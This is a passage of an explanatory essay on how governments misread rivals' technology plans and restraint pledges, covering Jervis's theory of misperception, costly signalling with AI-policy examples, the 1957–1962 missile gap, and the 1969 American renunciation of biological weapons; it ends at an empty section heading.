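# How Misread Technology Plans and Pledges Have Fed Competition Between Rival States

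## How states judge a rival's intentions from its public papers

Governments judge what rival states intend partly from the papers those states publish, such as expert panel reports, ten-year visions, research programmes and promises not to build something. Each of these is a policy signal, meaning any public act or text from which a rival infers what a state intends to do. The inference is often sound, but sometimes it is a misreading, meaning that later evidence shows it was wrong. By then, the government that made it may have bought weapons or started a programme in response. The best-known case is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many Americans believed in a Soviet lead in long-range missiles that did not exist. The same problem now arises with promises by companies and governments to limit, test or slow AI development.

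Much of the theory goes back to Robert Jervis, an American political scientist who began using psychology and diplomatic history in the late 1960s to study how leaders perceive one another.

### The ladder of documents

Official-looking texts differ a great deal in how much stands behind them. One can arrange them as a ladder.

| Rung | What stands behind it | What it costs to drop |
| --- | --- | --- |
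| Panel report | The opinions of its members | Almost nothing |
| Vision | A leader's or a ministry's name | Some embarrassment |
| Official plan | Ministries with tasks and deadlines | Embarrassment, and quarrels between ministries |
| Funded programme | A budget, staff, contracts | The money already spent, and angry contractors |
| Law | A legislature's vote | Another vote |
| Deployment | Working equipment and people who can use it | Dismantling it |

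A panel report is an advisory document that recommends action to a government without binding or funding it. Visions and official plans tend to contain aspirational targets, which are goals without the budget, authority or technical means to guarantee them. A commitment is a decision backed by money, law or deployed hardware that would be hard to reverse, and it begins at roughly the stage of a funded programme.

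Ranking public papers by how firmly they commit a state gives only a rough guide to its intentions. The United States Congress can authorise a programme without ever passing the separate act that would fund it, so a law may be weaker evidence of intent than a modest research budget. Promises of restraint also vary in strength, from a line in a speech to a factory dismantled in front of inspectors. A panel report may share its title, vocabulary and even its authors with the programme it recommends, so readers abroad can easily mistake the report for the programme.

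### Why outsiders lose track of the rungs

Translation can hide how binding a plan is. Chinese has two words, *jihua* and *guihua*, that both become "plan" in English. *Jihua* carries the older sense of quotas set by the state, while *guihua* is closer to an outline. When Beijing changed the term for its five-year documents from *jihua* to *guihua* in the 2000s, English-language readers still saw them called "five-year plans."

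A shared language does not prevent misunderstanding. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) proposed that misunderstanding is likely when sender and receiver have different concerns and information in mind. His example comes from within one army. In late November 1941, Washington warned General Short at Pearl Harbor to expect "hostile action", meaning an attack from outside. Short, whose command thought sabotage was the main danger, took it to mean sabotage. Jervis also thought that drafters are badly placed to notice such misunderstandings, because people who have spent months on a plan know what to look for in it and forget that other readers do not.

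Secrecy hides evidence that would help readers put a public text in context. Governments publish their visions, but usually not the minutes in which a finance ministry refused the money. Secrecy also means that officials in the same government may read a rival's statements with different knowledge. Jervis cites the former American official Roger Hilsman, who observed that colleagues who knew about the secret U-2 flights over the Soviet Union could make better sense of some Soviet statements than colleagues who did not. Jervis adds that this knowledge could also mislead officials if they wrongly assumed that the Soviet speaker had the flights in mind.

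Leaders also tend to see a rival's behaviour as, in Jervis's words, "more centralized, disciplined, and coordinated than it is". They know that their own policies come out of bargaining, muddle and ignored instructions, but they see only the finished product of a rival's decisions and construct a rational explanation for it that would never fit their own. A related error is to take one ministry for the whole government. In 1918 the Allied ambassadors in Japan talked mostly with Foreign Minister Motono, who favoured intervening in Siberia even without American consent. Their governments concluded that Japan was getting ready to do so, but Motono was in a minority. Observers also treat private firms as part of the state. According to work that Patell and Guest cite in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory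 whose AlphaGo program reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. Readers who make these errors can easily mistake a think tank's proposal for national policy.

Jervis suspected that leaders had more often wrongly believed others were planning major acts against them than been lulled by an aggressor. This was his impression from history, not a count of cases. He did not conclude that leaders should correct for this lean towards alarm, since they may consider a needless cycle of arms and tension less harmful than trusting an enemy.

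### The security dilemma

Errors of this kind do more harm because states often cannot arm without frightening each other. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates this with the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid a rival's coast, stop its trade and cut off its colonies. Before the First World War, the Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the English position half correct. Germany's navy was aimed at Britain, but the British overlooked how vulnerable German colonies and trade already were to their own navy.

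He found a smaller example in a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain gained if it alone built a line, and was much worse off if only Russia did. If both built, each spent a good deal of money and was no better off. The memorandum therefore favoured building, and did not mention the possibility that neither side would build.

Leaders cannot bind their successors, so even a state that trusts a rival's present government has some reason to prepare. The strength of that reason depends on the technology. In *Robert Jervis*, a profile from 2000, Snyder explains Jervis's argument that the security dilemma eases when defence is easier than attack, and most of all when others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A public plan for faster computers or better software fails that second test almost by definition, since the same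 machines serve both purposes.

When a rival's paper looks threatening, a state can respond wrongly in two opposite ways. Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* describes both, and a set of MIT OpenCourseWare course notes, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, compares them. In the spiral model, one side threatens or punishes the other, expecting better behaviour. The other becomes more aggressive out of anger or fear, the first decides it was too mild and punishes harder, and two states with minor differences can end up at war. In the deterrence model, the mistake is a concession, which the other side reads as weakness. It then asks for more and does not believe the warnings when they finally come. Conciliation helps in the first case and firmness in the second, so a state that mistakes one case for the other makes the conflict worse.

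Threats are safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, because such a state is only probing to see whether anyone has noticed. Concessions are riskier when the other state is strong, when its claims are illegitimate, or when what it demands would help it take more. A government reading a foreign plan usually doesn't know which of these conditions hold. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, warned that a state's conduct alone rarely settles the question, since the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss. For example, for at least ten years after the Franco-Prussian War, most European statesmen thought the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, had aggressive plans. His main goal was to keep things as they were, but the manoeuvres with which he kept the peace looked much like the earlier ones with which he had prepared for war.

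Another set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes uses the word "spiral" only for conflicts fueled by misperception, not for those that come from competition for security. The distinction is useful because two governments can read each other's papers quite accurately and still race each other.

### What makes a signal believable

A hostile state and a frightened one can publish the same paper, so a careful reader looks for evidence that would be hard to fake. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis separated signals, which a state can easily send whatever its intentions, from indices, which it cannot fake because they demand too much or are too much a part of what the state is. An announcement that a country will build missiles is a signal, while the concrete poured for their silos is an index. Snyder traces the modern distinction between cheap talk and costly signals to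 this one. Cheap talk is equally easy for sincere and insincere states, while a costly signal is an act that would be much harder for an insincere state. The two distinctions differ slightly, because an index can be unintentional.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signals. Leaders tie their hands when they make a commitment before an audience that will punish them for backing down. They sink costs when they take an action that is costly at once, such as mobilising troops. In Fearon's game model, leaders never bluff with either kind, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon also notes that the logic that rules out bluffing does not seem to work in some real cases, and that the model does not explain why.

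Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two kinds of costly signal differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. These two yes-or-no properties give four combinations, so Fearon's list was missing two. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied all four kinds to AI in its 2023 paper *Decoding Intentions*.

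| Type of cost | When the sender pays | Does it depend on later conduct? | AI example from CSET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: only a sender who breaks the promise pays | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment | Later, often in stages | No | Sustained verification; accounting for AI chips in data centres |
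| Reducible | Now | Yes: a sender who keeps the promise can recover some of it | Investment in more interpretable models |

Reducible costs are the least familiar of the four. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantánamo. The evacuation had an immediate cost, but it would also have made a war less costly, so it made the threat of war more credible. Quek notes that one of the key items Khrushchev received just before he wrote to propose a settlement was a Soviet intelligence report that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties.

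Quek then tested the four types of signal on 1,707 American adults. Each read about a country that threatens war over a piece of territory and sends a signal whose cost was 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then judged how likely the country was to carry out the threat. For sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, a cost of 2 did not raise belief above its level at 0, but a cost of 10 did. Only reducible costs raised belief at both steps, from 0 to 2 and from 2 to 10. The participants were members of the public responding to a bare scenario, so the result is weak evidence of how an intelligence agency works, but it suggests that a small cost may not make a threat more believable.

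It also tested threats, and promises of restraint are harder to make credible. Patell and Guest consider a United States that might one day hold overwhelming power through AI and wants others to believe it would not use that power to destroy them. Sunk costs do not help much, because an aggressive state gains even more than a restrained one from being left alone until it is strong, and so would accept the same costs. Tied hands work only if someone would punish a broken promise, but voters may not mind one made to an adversary, and foreign governments may have lost the means to retaliate. A public commitment to test models, which CSET classes as tied hands, is likewise cheap talk if nobody would punish a breach. Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs, such as assets in escrow that the state forfeits if it breaks its word, provided the sum is large enough to outweigh the gains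 from doing so.

Cheap talk can still change what states believe about a rival's intentions. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) shows this in a bargaining model where a threatened state can arm, find allies or strike first, as well as back down or stand firm. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Min and Katagiri 2019) draws on documents and finds that the White House learned mainly from material actions, and that private messages, though also cheap talk, were clearer than public pronouncements. By that comparison, published papers are the weakest evidence of the three.

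### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how little a government learns from a pledge that restrained and unrestrained rivals are almost equally likely to make. Suppose a government is 30% confident that its rival is restrained. The rival then issues an easy pledge, one that 90% of restrained states and 80% of unrestrained states would make. The probability that the rival is restrained and pledges is 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, and the probability that it is unrestrained and pledges is 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56. The pledge therefore raises the government's confidence from 30% to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.56), or about 33%.

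If the rival takes a burdensome step that 60% of restrained states would take but only 6% of unrestrained ones, confidence that it is restrained rises from 30% to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.042), or about 81%. The increase is large because restrained states are 10 times as likely as unrestrained ones to take the step, while the ratio for the easy pledge is only 9 to 8. The absolute likelihoods matter much less, so the step is stronger evidence even though fewer restrained states would take it than would make the pledge.

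If a rival declines to make even the easy pledge, the reader's confidence in it falls to about 18%. Every state therefore has a good reason to make the pledge, and making it reveals little about a state's intentions. A reader who starts at 5% confidence reaches only about 34% after the rival performs the act that requires real sacrifice, and may reasonably keep arming. The 6% chance that an aggressive state would perform that act is also a guess. If Patell and Guest are right that such a state will sacrifice heavily to be trusted, the true chance might be 30%, and the act would then raise the confidence of a reader who starts at 30% only to 46%.

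The same calculation applies to an alarming paper, such as a panel report. The reader compares how often a state would publish such a report if it intended a crash programme with how often it would do so if it did not. When the report is low-ranking, the two figures are close, so it should barely change anyone's view of the state's intentions.

### Four questions for each case

To find out whether a government misread a rival's paper, and what came of it, one needs answers to four questions.

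1. What was the document? This means its rung at the time of publication, whatever it later became.
2. How did people in the rival state read it? Different agencies often read it differently, and the reading that reached the leader may not have been the best one.
3. What did the reader do next? An alarmed memorandum is one thing and a new weapons programme another. The programme may also have had causes at home that would have produced it without any foreign paper.
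4. What did later evidence show? Archives, inspections and the hardware itself can reveal what the author of the document intended, though often decades afterwards and seldom completely.

The last answer determines whether there was a misreading, but not whether the reader was foolish. Jervis pointed out that Winston Churchill, like Neville Chamberlain, fitted each Nazi action to beliefs he already held, and that Churchill's being right owed little to handling evidence better.

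## The missile gap, 1957 to 1962

From late 1957 until 1961, many Americans feared a Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach one superpower from the other's territory and against which neither side had a defence. In 1960 American agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have between 50 and 200 ICBM launchers in mid-1961, when it actually had four. A secret advisory report to President Eisenhower helped to spread the alarm, but American analysts were wrong mainly because of Soviet boasts, Soviet secrecy and their own assumptions about what Moscow wanted.

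### From bombers to missiles

Fear of a missile gap grew out of an earlier fear of a bomber gap. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 of the new long-range Bison bombers, and Air Force Intelligence assumed that the Soviets had built about twice that number. The next year, American agencies forecast in a National Intelligence Estimate that within four or five years the Soviets could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States. These secret estimates gave the common view of the CIA, the State Department and the armed services, with disagreements in footnotes.

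Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection from the CIA and the Kennedy Library, reprints the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of how that forecast proved wrong. CIA economists studied photographs of the Bison bombers' tail numbers and found numbers ending in 0 to 4 but none ending in 5 to 9. The factory was therefore building Bisons in batches of five, not the ten the Air Force had assumed, and true output was about half the estimate. The Air Force answered that the sample was too small. The dispute was still going on when Moscow announced, on 26 August 1957, that it had tested an ICBM. On 4 October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

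In November the agencies forecast 500 Soviet ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if Moscow ran a crash programme. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961. Kaplan charges that Air Force Intelligence had changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500. Howard Stoertz, who worked on the estimates at the CIA, recalled better reasons for the forecast. In an interview for the television series *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1986), now in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, he said that a flurry of missile tests, together with the satellites, had persuaded analysts that the Soviet programme was bigger and more vigorous than they had thought.

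Both accounts can be true. Sputnik was what Jervis calls an index, because no state can fake a satellite in orbit. But it was evidence of Soviet engineering ability, and the analysts had no comparable evidence of how many missiles the Soviet Union was building or where it was deploying them.

### The Gaither report

In April 1957 the National Security Council asked for studies of fallout shelters and civil defence, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. One of these went to the Security Resources Panel, a group of outside advisers under the lawyer H. Rowan Gaither. More than ninety advisers and staff took part, and they widened the question about shelters to assess the whole nuclear balance. The panel presented its report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), to the council on 7 November, and it soon became known as the Gaither Report.

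The panel feared most for the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the bomber force on which American deterrence rested. If Soviet missiles could destroy the bombers on their bases, the United States might have little left to strike back with. The panel wrote that the threat might become "critical in 1959 or early 1960". By 1959 the Soviets would probably have a significant number of ICBMs with megaton warheads, while the United States would probably have neither a matching force nor any early warning of a missile attack.

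The panel wanted SAC to get its bombers into the air faster, spread them over more bases and shelter many of them. It also wanted to raise the planned number of American ICBMs from 80 to 600, and of shorter-range missiles based overseas from 60 to 240. These measures would cost about $19 billion from 1959 to 1963. Another $25 billion would go to protecting civilians, including air defences and a system for shooting down missiles over cities, though newspapers later called the whole sum civil defence. In the most expensive year, 1961, the full programme would have added nearly $12 billion to a defence budget of $38 billion.

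The panel members proposed a great deal while admitting how little they knew. They wrote that the country had "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities, and urged the government to take some risks to get more. They judged Moscow expansionist because they had found no evidence since 1945 to refute that conclusion, a weak test that left the burden of proof on the Soviet Union.

Eisenhower declined most of the advice. In January 1958 he approved a council decision that called for further reports. In 1976 the congressional Joint Committee on Defense Production reprinted the text as *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* and noted in a foreword that, apart from a slight rise in defence spending, the report had no immediate effect on strategic programmes. The committee also complained that the panel had entirely neglected arms control. This is unfair, since the panel's timetable of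 the threat ends by stressing the need for a dependable agreement to limit arms.

The substance of the report was already public by the time of that January decision. On 20 December 1957 the *Washington Post* ran a front-page story by Chalmers Roberts headlined "Secret report sees U.S. in grave peril" (quoted in *Soviet Progress vs. American Enterprise*). Eisenhower responded that the panel's conclusions were no more important than those of other study groups, according to *Secret 1957 Study Released by U.S.* (Gwertzman, 1973). Neither he nor Kennedy would publish the full text, which stayed classified until January 1973.

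The panel's report, on the lowest rung of the ladder, alarmed Americans first, so the episode does not begin with one rival misreading the other's papers. The leak gave Eisenhower's critics in Congress a prediction of disaster with a date attached, from a panel with access to secrets, but they could not read the pages that supported it. Far less is known about the leak's effect in Moscow.

### Khrushchev's boasts

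Soviet statements had been exaggerating the missile programme since January 1957. On 5 February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, went further and said that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". He added that this was neither rhetoric nor a threat. He had good reason to want the Western powers to believe him, because he was pressing them to leave Berlin.

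The CIA did not immediately accept Khrushchev's claim that mass production of missiles had begun. Roland Inlow, who ran its guided missiles branch, asked the section that monitored Soviet broadcasts to analyse Moscow's rocket claims. In June 1959, he and his colleague Edward Proctor wrote their own assessment, which accepted the claim as fact. But the claim was weak evidence, because a Soviet leader with four missiles had at least as much reason to make it as one with four hundred.

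Stoertz admitted that the boasting had "deceived us somewhat". He explained that the analysts had good information on Soviet missile tests but poor means of finding out about deployment, and that they knew how much trouble American engineers were having with a comparable weapon. The false claim about production was consistent with what they knew about testing, and they had no facts about launch sites to check it against. Unlike most misreadings, this one resulted from deliberate deception. Soviet secrecy helped, because Americans supposed that it hid strength when it hid weakness.

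### How the analysts built their forecasts

Analysts began their estimates of future Soviet missile numbers with the factories. Air Force Intelligence took the floor space of missile plants, worked out its most efficient use, and applied the "learning curve", an American aircraft makers' rule of thumb that output rises as workers gain experience. It then assumed that more plants would open once the existing ones reached peak output. The February 1960 estimate ranged from the output of one plant to the output of two.

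This method gives a ceiling on what a country could build. To judge how close the Soviets would come to it, the analysts asked how many missiles an attack on SAC's bases would need, and assumed that Moscow wanted about that many. By August 1960 they reported that small changes in the assumptions changed the answer widely. *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, their estimate, since published by the State Department, concedes that there was not enough direct evidence to establish the scale or pace of the programme. It relied in part on Soviet strategic ideas, general production habits and the analysts' own sense of the programme's tempo. In a June 1961 annex on method, the CIA (1961) likewise said that bomber estimates rested mainly on good information about production and units in service, while missile estimates relied much more on indirect evidence.

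The number of Soviet test flights was a better check on the forecast. By the summer of 1958 the Soviets had fired six ICBMs. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the maker of the American Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was missing or hiding many more, and the two men took the complaint to Allen Dulles, the CIA's director. An interagency committee looked for the extra tests and found none. It guessed that Lanphier's sources had counted shorter-range missiles. Lanphier then pointed out that six tests were far too few for a country about to deploy a hundred missiles, since his company expected to need at least twenty before a missile was ready. He was right, and the sensible conclusion was that the forecast was too high.

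The CIA reached that conclusion slowly. In August 1959 a panel of missile experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft counted 25 Soviet ICBM tests where it had expected 30 to 40 and judged the pace "deliberate". The agencies dropped the idea of a Soviet crash programme. They also began to count missiles on launchers, having learned from the American programme how much equipment and building work a launch site needs. Inlow estimated on that basis that a Soviet force of 500 missiles would have needed up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen any sign of them. In the spring of 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan.

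The services disagreed about what this absence meant. Army intelligence officers protested that the failure to find missiles was also evidence, and that ignoring it led to overestimates. Air Force officers replied that the U-2 spy planes had not flown over most of the Soviet Union. Some in SAC's intelligence branch went further and told audiences that missiles were hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. The forecasts still came down, though at very different speeds.

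| Date of estimate | Whose figure | Soviet ICBM launchers, mid-1961 | Soviet ICBM launchers, mid-1963 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 1960 | Majority | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| | Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960 | CIA | 150 | 400 |
| | Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| | Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| June 1961 | Majority | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| | Army and Navy | "a few" | 100–200 |
| | Air Force | at least 120 | 550 |
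| September 1961 | Majority | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| | Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |
| Later count | | 4 | 91 |

Kaplan attributes the spread in the estimates to competition for money. The Air Force was asking Congress for bombers and missiles, and a large Soviet force justified a large American one. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for the same budget, saw a small Soviet force. Stoertz, who knew many of the officers, thought most of them were sincere, because someone from SAC would expect any sensible great power to build a big intercontinental force. The estimates match the services' budget interests so closely that self-interest must have played some part. But it cannot explain the whole error, because the CIA was not seeking money for missiles, and in August 1960 it was still forecasting a Soviet force for the following summer nearly forty times its true size.

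British analysts worked from raw intelligence very similar to the Americans', some of it perhaps identical, and their estimates of Soviet ICBMs were more accurate. For most of the period, though, they did poorly on medium-range missiles, the kind that could reach Britain. The Americans did better on these. In 1960 they forecast about 250 medium-range launchers for mid-1961, which photographs later confirmed. The two countries' estimates differed because their analysts brought different assumptions to the evidence.

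### Who knew what

Even in Washington, few people saw the full argument over Soviet missile numbers. Most Democratic senators took their figures from Symington, who got them from the Air Force. Strategists at the RAND Corporation, the Air Force's research contractor, tested their conclusions against what they thought were cautious estimates of 150 or 250 Soviet missiles. They did not know that some agencies were by then predicting 50, because RAND no longer received the joint estimates after 1958.

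Eisenhower had the most complete picture. When talk of a missile gap spread in 1958, he sent an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had become of the bomber gap, and learned that it had rested on false assumptions about factories. He also knew what the U-2 had and had not photographed, but could not say so in public. In January 1960 his officials reported smaller numbers because the pace of testing had been slow, but they explained the change badly. Thomas Gates, the Secretary of Defense, told a House committee that analysts now looked at what the Soviets intended to do, rather than at what they could do, as before. Critics took this to mean that the administration was reading Russian minds. As Stoertz told it, Symington accused the government of cooking the intelligence books to balance the budget books.

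### The photographs

The U-2 had been flying over the Soviet Union since 1956 and photographed Tyuratam in August 1957. It could confirm a site that analysts already suspected, but it could not search such a large country. Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, out of concern about Soviet protests and the chance of arms control talks. The overflights ended on 1 May 1960, when the Soviets shot down Francis Gary Powers, whose route included Plesetsk and Yur'ya, where launch sites were under construction.

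To settle the question, the CIA had to show that there was no large missile force anywhere in the Soviet Union, which required photographs of very large areas. Corona, its first photographic satellite, first succeeded on its fourteenth attempt, in August 1960. That one mission returned more usable film of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The images were coarse, but as they covered more sites, analysts saw that the launch complexes in the field closely resembled those at the test range, so they knew what to look for. They ruled out the suspected sites one after another.

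Meanwhile Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, was meeting British and American officers. In the spring of 1961 he told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev's ICBM force barely existed. In June US intelligence agencies were still unsure whether they had found so little because their coverage had gaps or because there was little to find. On 21 September 1961, their estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, though the Air Force dissented. The agencies had good coverage of only a little more than half the likely deployment areas, so they were still extrapolating, but their forecast of 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963 proved sound.

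The missile gap was real, but it favoured the United States. The Soviet Union had four ICBMs and the United States had about forty, according to *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, who was a RAND strategist at the time.

The September analysts also worked out that the forecasts had failed because they were based on how many missiles Soviet factories could make. The first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, was reliable and powerful, but it was bulky, needed a lot of ground equipment and used fuel that crews could not keep in it for long. The analysts concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and press on with a smaller successor. That decision seems to have come about a year before Khrushchev announced mass production.

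### What Kennedy built

John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. Soon after he took office, his Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, told reporters informally that he had not found one. McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, recalled in an interview with the Boston broadcaster WGBH that this had greatly embarrassed the White House. The administration still sped up deliveries of Polaris, a missile that submarines could launch underwater, and expanded production capacity for Minuteman, a solid-fuelled ICBM for underground silos.

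In another interview for the same television series, *Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), Gilpatric described how the size of the Minuteman force was decided. The Air Force first spoke of several thousand missiles, then came down to 2,000. After months of argument, McNamara recommended 1,000 and Kennedy agreed. The Air Force was so unhappy that it won over the Secretary of Labor, who was visiting missile sites to settle strikes, and he took its case to the president. Gilpatric attributed the Air Force's ambition partly to fear that the Navy was getting ahead with Polaris.

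Kennedy's 1,000 Minuteman missiles were well above the 600 ICBMs of all types that the Gaither panel had wanted. A Soviet official who took the panel's leaked report for American policy in 1957 would have been wrong about Eisenhower's plans and would later have underestimated Kennedy's.

The false gap cannot have been the only cause of this force, because the administration was still expanding production after the September estimate had shown that the gap did not exist. Both weapons also answered a real worry. Bombers on open runways were vulnerable to a modest number of missiles, and basing missiles in silos or submarines was a sound remedy whether the Soviets had four ICBMs or four hundred. The scare had more effect on the timing and scale of the buildup. After Sputnik the government started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, and by 1961 these had contractors,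 budgets and the support of generals. Kennedy cut the Air Force's request in half, but the scare had helped to raise that request.

### Gilpatric's speech and the missiles in Cuba

On 21 October 1961 Gilpatric told a meeting of businessmen in Hot Springs, Virginia, how strong the United States was. In the speech, which Time's *Our Real Strength* printed at length, he said the country had 600 heavy bombers and claimed that its forces could do as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviets could do by striking first. He also said the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to accept Kremlin boasts at face value (quoted in Real Time 1960s' *Kennedy Spokesman*). Kennedy had read the text beforehand and the Secretary of State had amended it. Gilpatric said the speech was meant to show Moscow that the United States would stand firm over Berlin and to persuade European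 allies to spend more on conventional forces.

The speech publicly showed Khrushchev that his bluff had failed. A Columbia University scholar thought the speech would have driven a Soviet intelligence officer "up the wall", according to a letter held by the National Library of Medicine. The scholar added that the US government had also briefed its NATO allies in detail, knowing that Soviet agents had penetrated some of them.

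The next year Khrushchev sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. He may have been trying to make up part of the missile force he had pretended to have. In mid-1962 the Soviets had 38 ICBM launchers, but they had hundreds of launchers for medium-range missiles, which could hit Europe but not the United States from Soviet territory. Moving some of these missiles to Cuba, where they could reach American cities, was the quickest way to make up some of the shortfall.

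The evidence that Gilpatric's speech led Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba is nonetheless thin. It consists of the order of events and a plausible motive, and Khrushchev had other possible motives. The United States had backed an invasion of Cuba in April 1961 and was placing its own medium-range missiles in Turkey. John McCone, Dulles's successor at the CIA, listed the purposes of the deployment in a memorandum of 17 October 1962, beginning with what the missiles would provide to Cuba. The memorandum is printed in the State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*. Khrushchev's memoirs also put the defence of Cuba first and the balance of power second. Gilpatric said in another WGBH interview that he did not regard the missiles as a major strategic move and thought their main effect would be to complicate matters with NATO and over Berlin. Khrushchev already knew he was behind,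 so at most he learned from the speech that Washington knew too and would say so publicly.

### The Soviet build-up

The missiles that the Soviets deployed at home in the early 1960s were not a reply to the speech or to the Cuban crisis. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), an American estimate from October of that year that the State Department has since published, lists 105 to 120 operational ICBM launchers. It also lists 18 launch complexes with about 220 launchers finished or under construction. Work on all 18 had begun before December 1961, and sites on that scale take years to plan. Most of them held the SS-7, which was probably in development by about 1958.

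The much larger Soviet build-up later in the decade was more plausibly a reaction to American numbers. In 1963 the analysts saw no sign that Moscow was trying to match the United States in missiles and bombers. They were wrong about what followed, and a CIA history, *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, blames a failure to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice "to match or exceed" American missile deployments. Wanting to match those deployments was in some sense a response to them, and the humiliation over Cuba probably strengthened the wish. But Soviet leaders might have wanted a large force anyway. Even while calling the missile gap a hoax, Penkovsky warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, because millions of people were working towards it and the whole economy served one party's purposes.

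## The American renunciation of biological weapons and the Soviet programme, 1969 to 1992

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. It kept the promise and destroyed its stocks within about three years. Around the end of 1971 the Soviet leadership secretly approved a huge expansion of its own programme, and a few months later it signed a treaty banning such weapons. KGB officers told Soviet weapons scientists that the Americans were still making them in secret. Some accounts therefore conclude that Moscow disbelieved a true pledge, partly because American agencies had fed it false reports of a hidden programme. The Soviet records that might settle the matter are still secret, but most of the other evidence suggests that the Soviet programme grew because scientists and officers wanted it for their own reasons.

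### What Nixon gave up

Nixon explained in his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969, Public Papers of the Presidents) that his decision to renounce biological weapons followed the first full review of American chemical and biological policy in more than fifteen years. Tucker and Mahan write in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2009) that both superpowers had advanced biological capabilities by the late 1960s.

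The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson argued for giving up biological weapons in a September 1969 memorandum to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. According to the New York Review of Books, he warned that any technology the United States pioneered would leak and that other states would copy it. Meselson later told PBS Frontline's *Plague War* that the United States could already destroy whole countries with nuclear weapons, and asked, "Why pioneer it for other people?" A Soviet analyst could have followed this argument without trusting Nixon, since it rested on American self-interest.

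In February 1970 Nixon extended the ban to toxins. The United States then destroyed its entire stockpile, though it continued research on defences, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. American and foreign reporters watched the disposal. Because the United States had given up its weapons in front of witnesses, the pledge was much stronger evidence of its intentions than a line in a speech.

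However, destroying known weapons could not prove that a state had no hidden ones. A state that meant to cheat might well scrap an old stockpile and keep the laboratories that could design a better one. Soviet leaders later considered doing this. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Leitenberg (2014) cited Politburo papers from November 1986 onwards that proposed destroying the stockpile while keeping the rest of the programme.

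### A treaty without inspectors

Britain, which had already ended its own programme, proposed a treaty that would deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971. American and Soviet negotiators then agreed the final text of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition, retention and transfer of biological weapons. They removed two provisions of the British draft, a ban on research and a system of on-site verification. Governments signed the convention on 10 April 1972, and it entered into force in March 1975.

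Both omissions made compliance harder to judge. Since research remained legal, a state that obeyed the rules could keep laboratories that handled dangerous organisms for defensive purposes, and its rivals had no right to inspect them. Smithson (2025) notes in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that such facilities have few features visible from outside, and that much of their equipment is also used in medicine, farming and the food industry. The Corona satellites had settled the argument over the missile gap by photographing launch sites, but satellite photographs could not show whether a laboratory was making vaccines or weapons. It is similarly hard to judge whether companies are keeping the promises they made in 2026 to slow AI development.

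### The Soviet expansion

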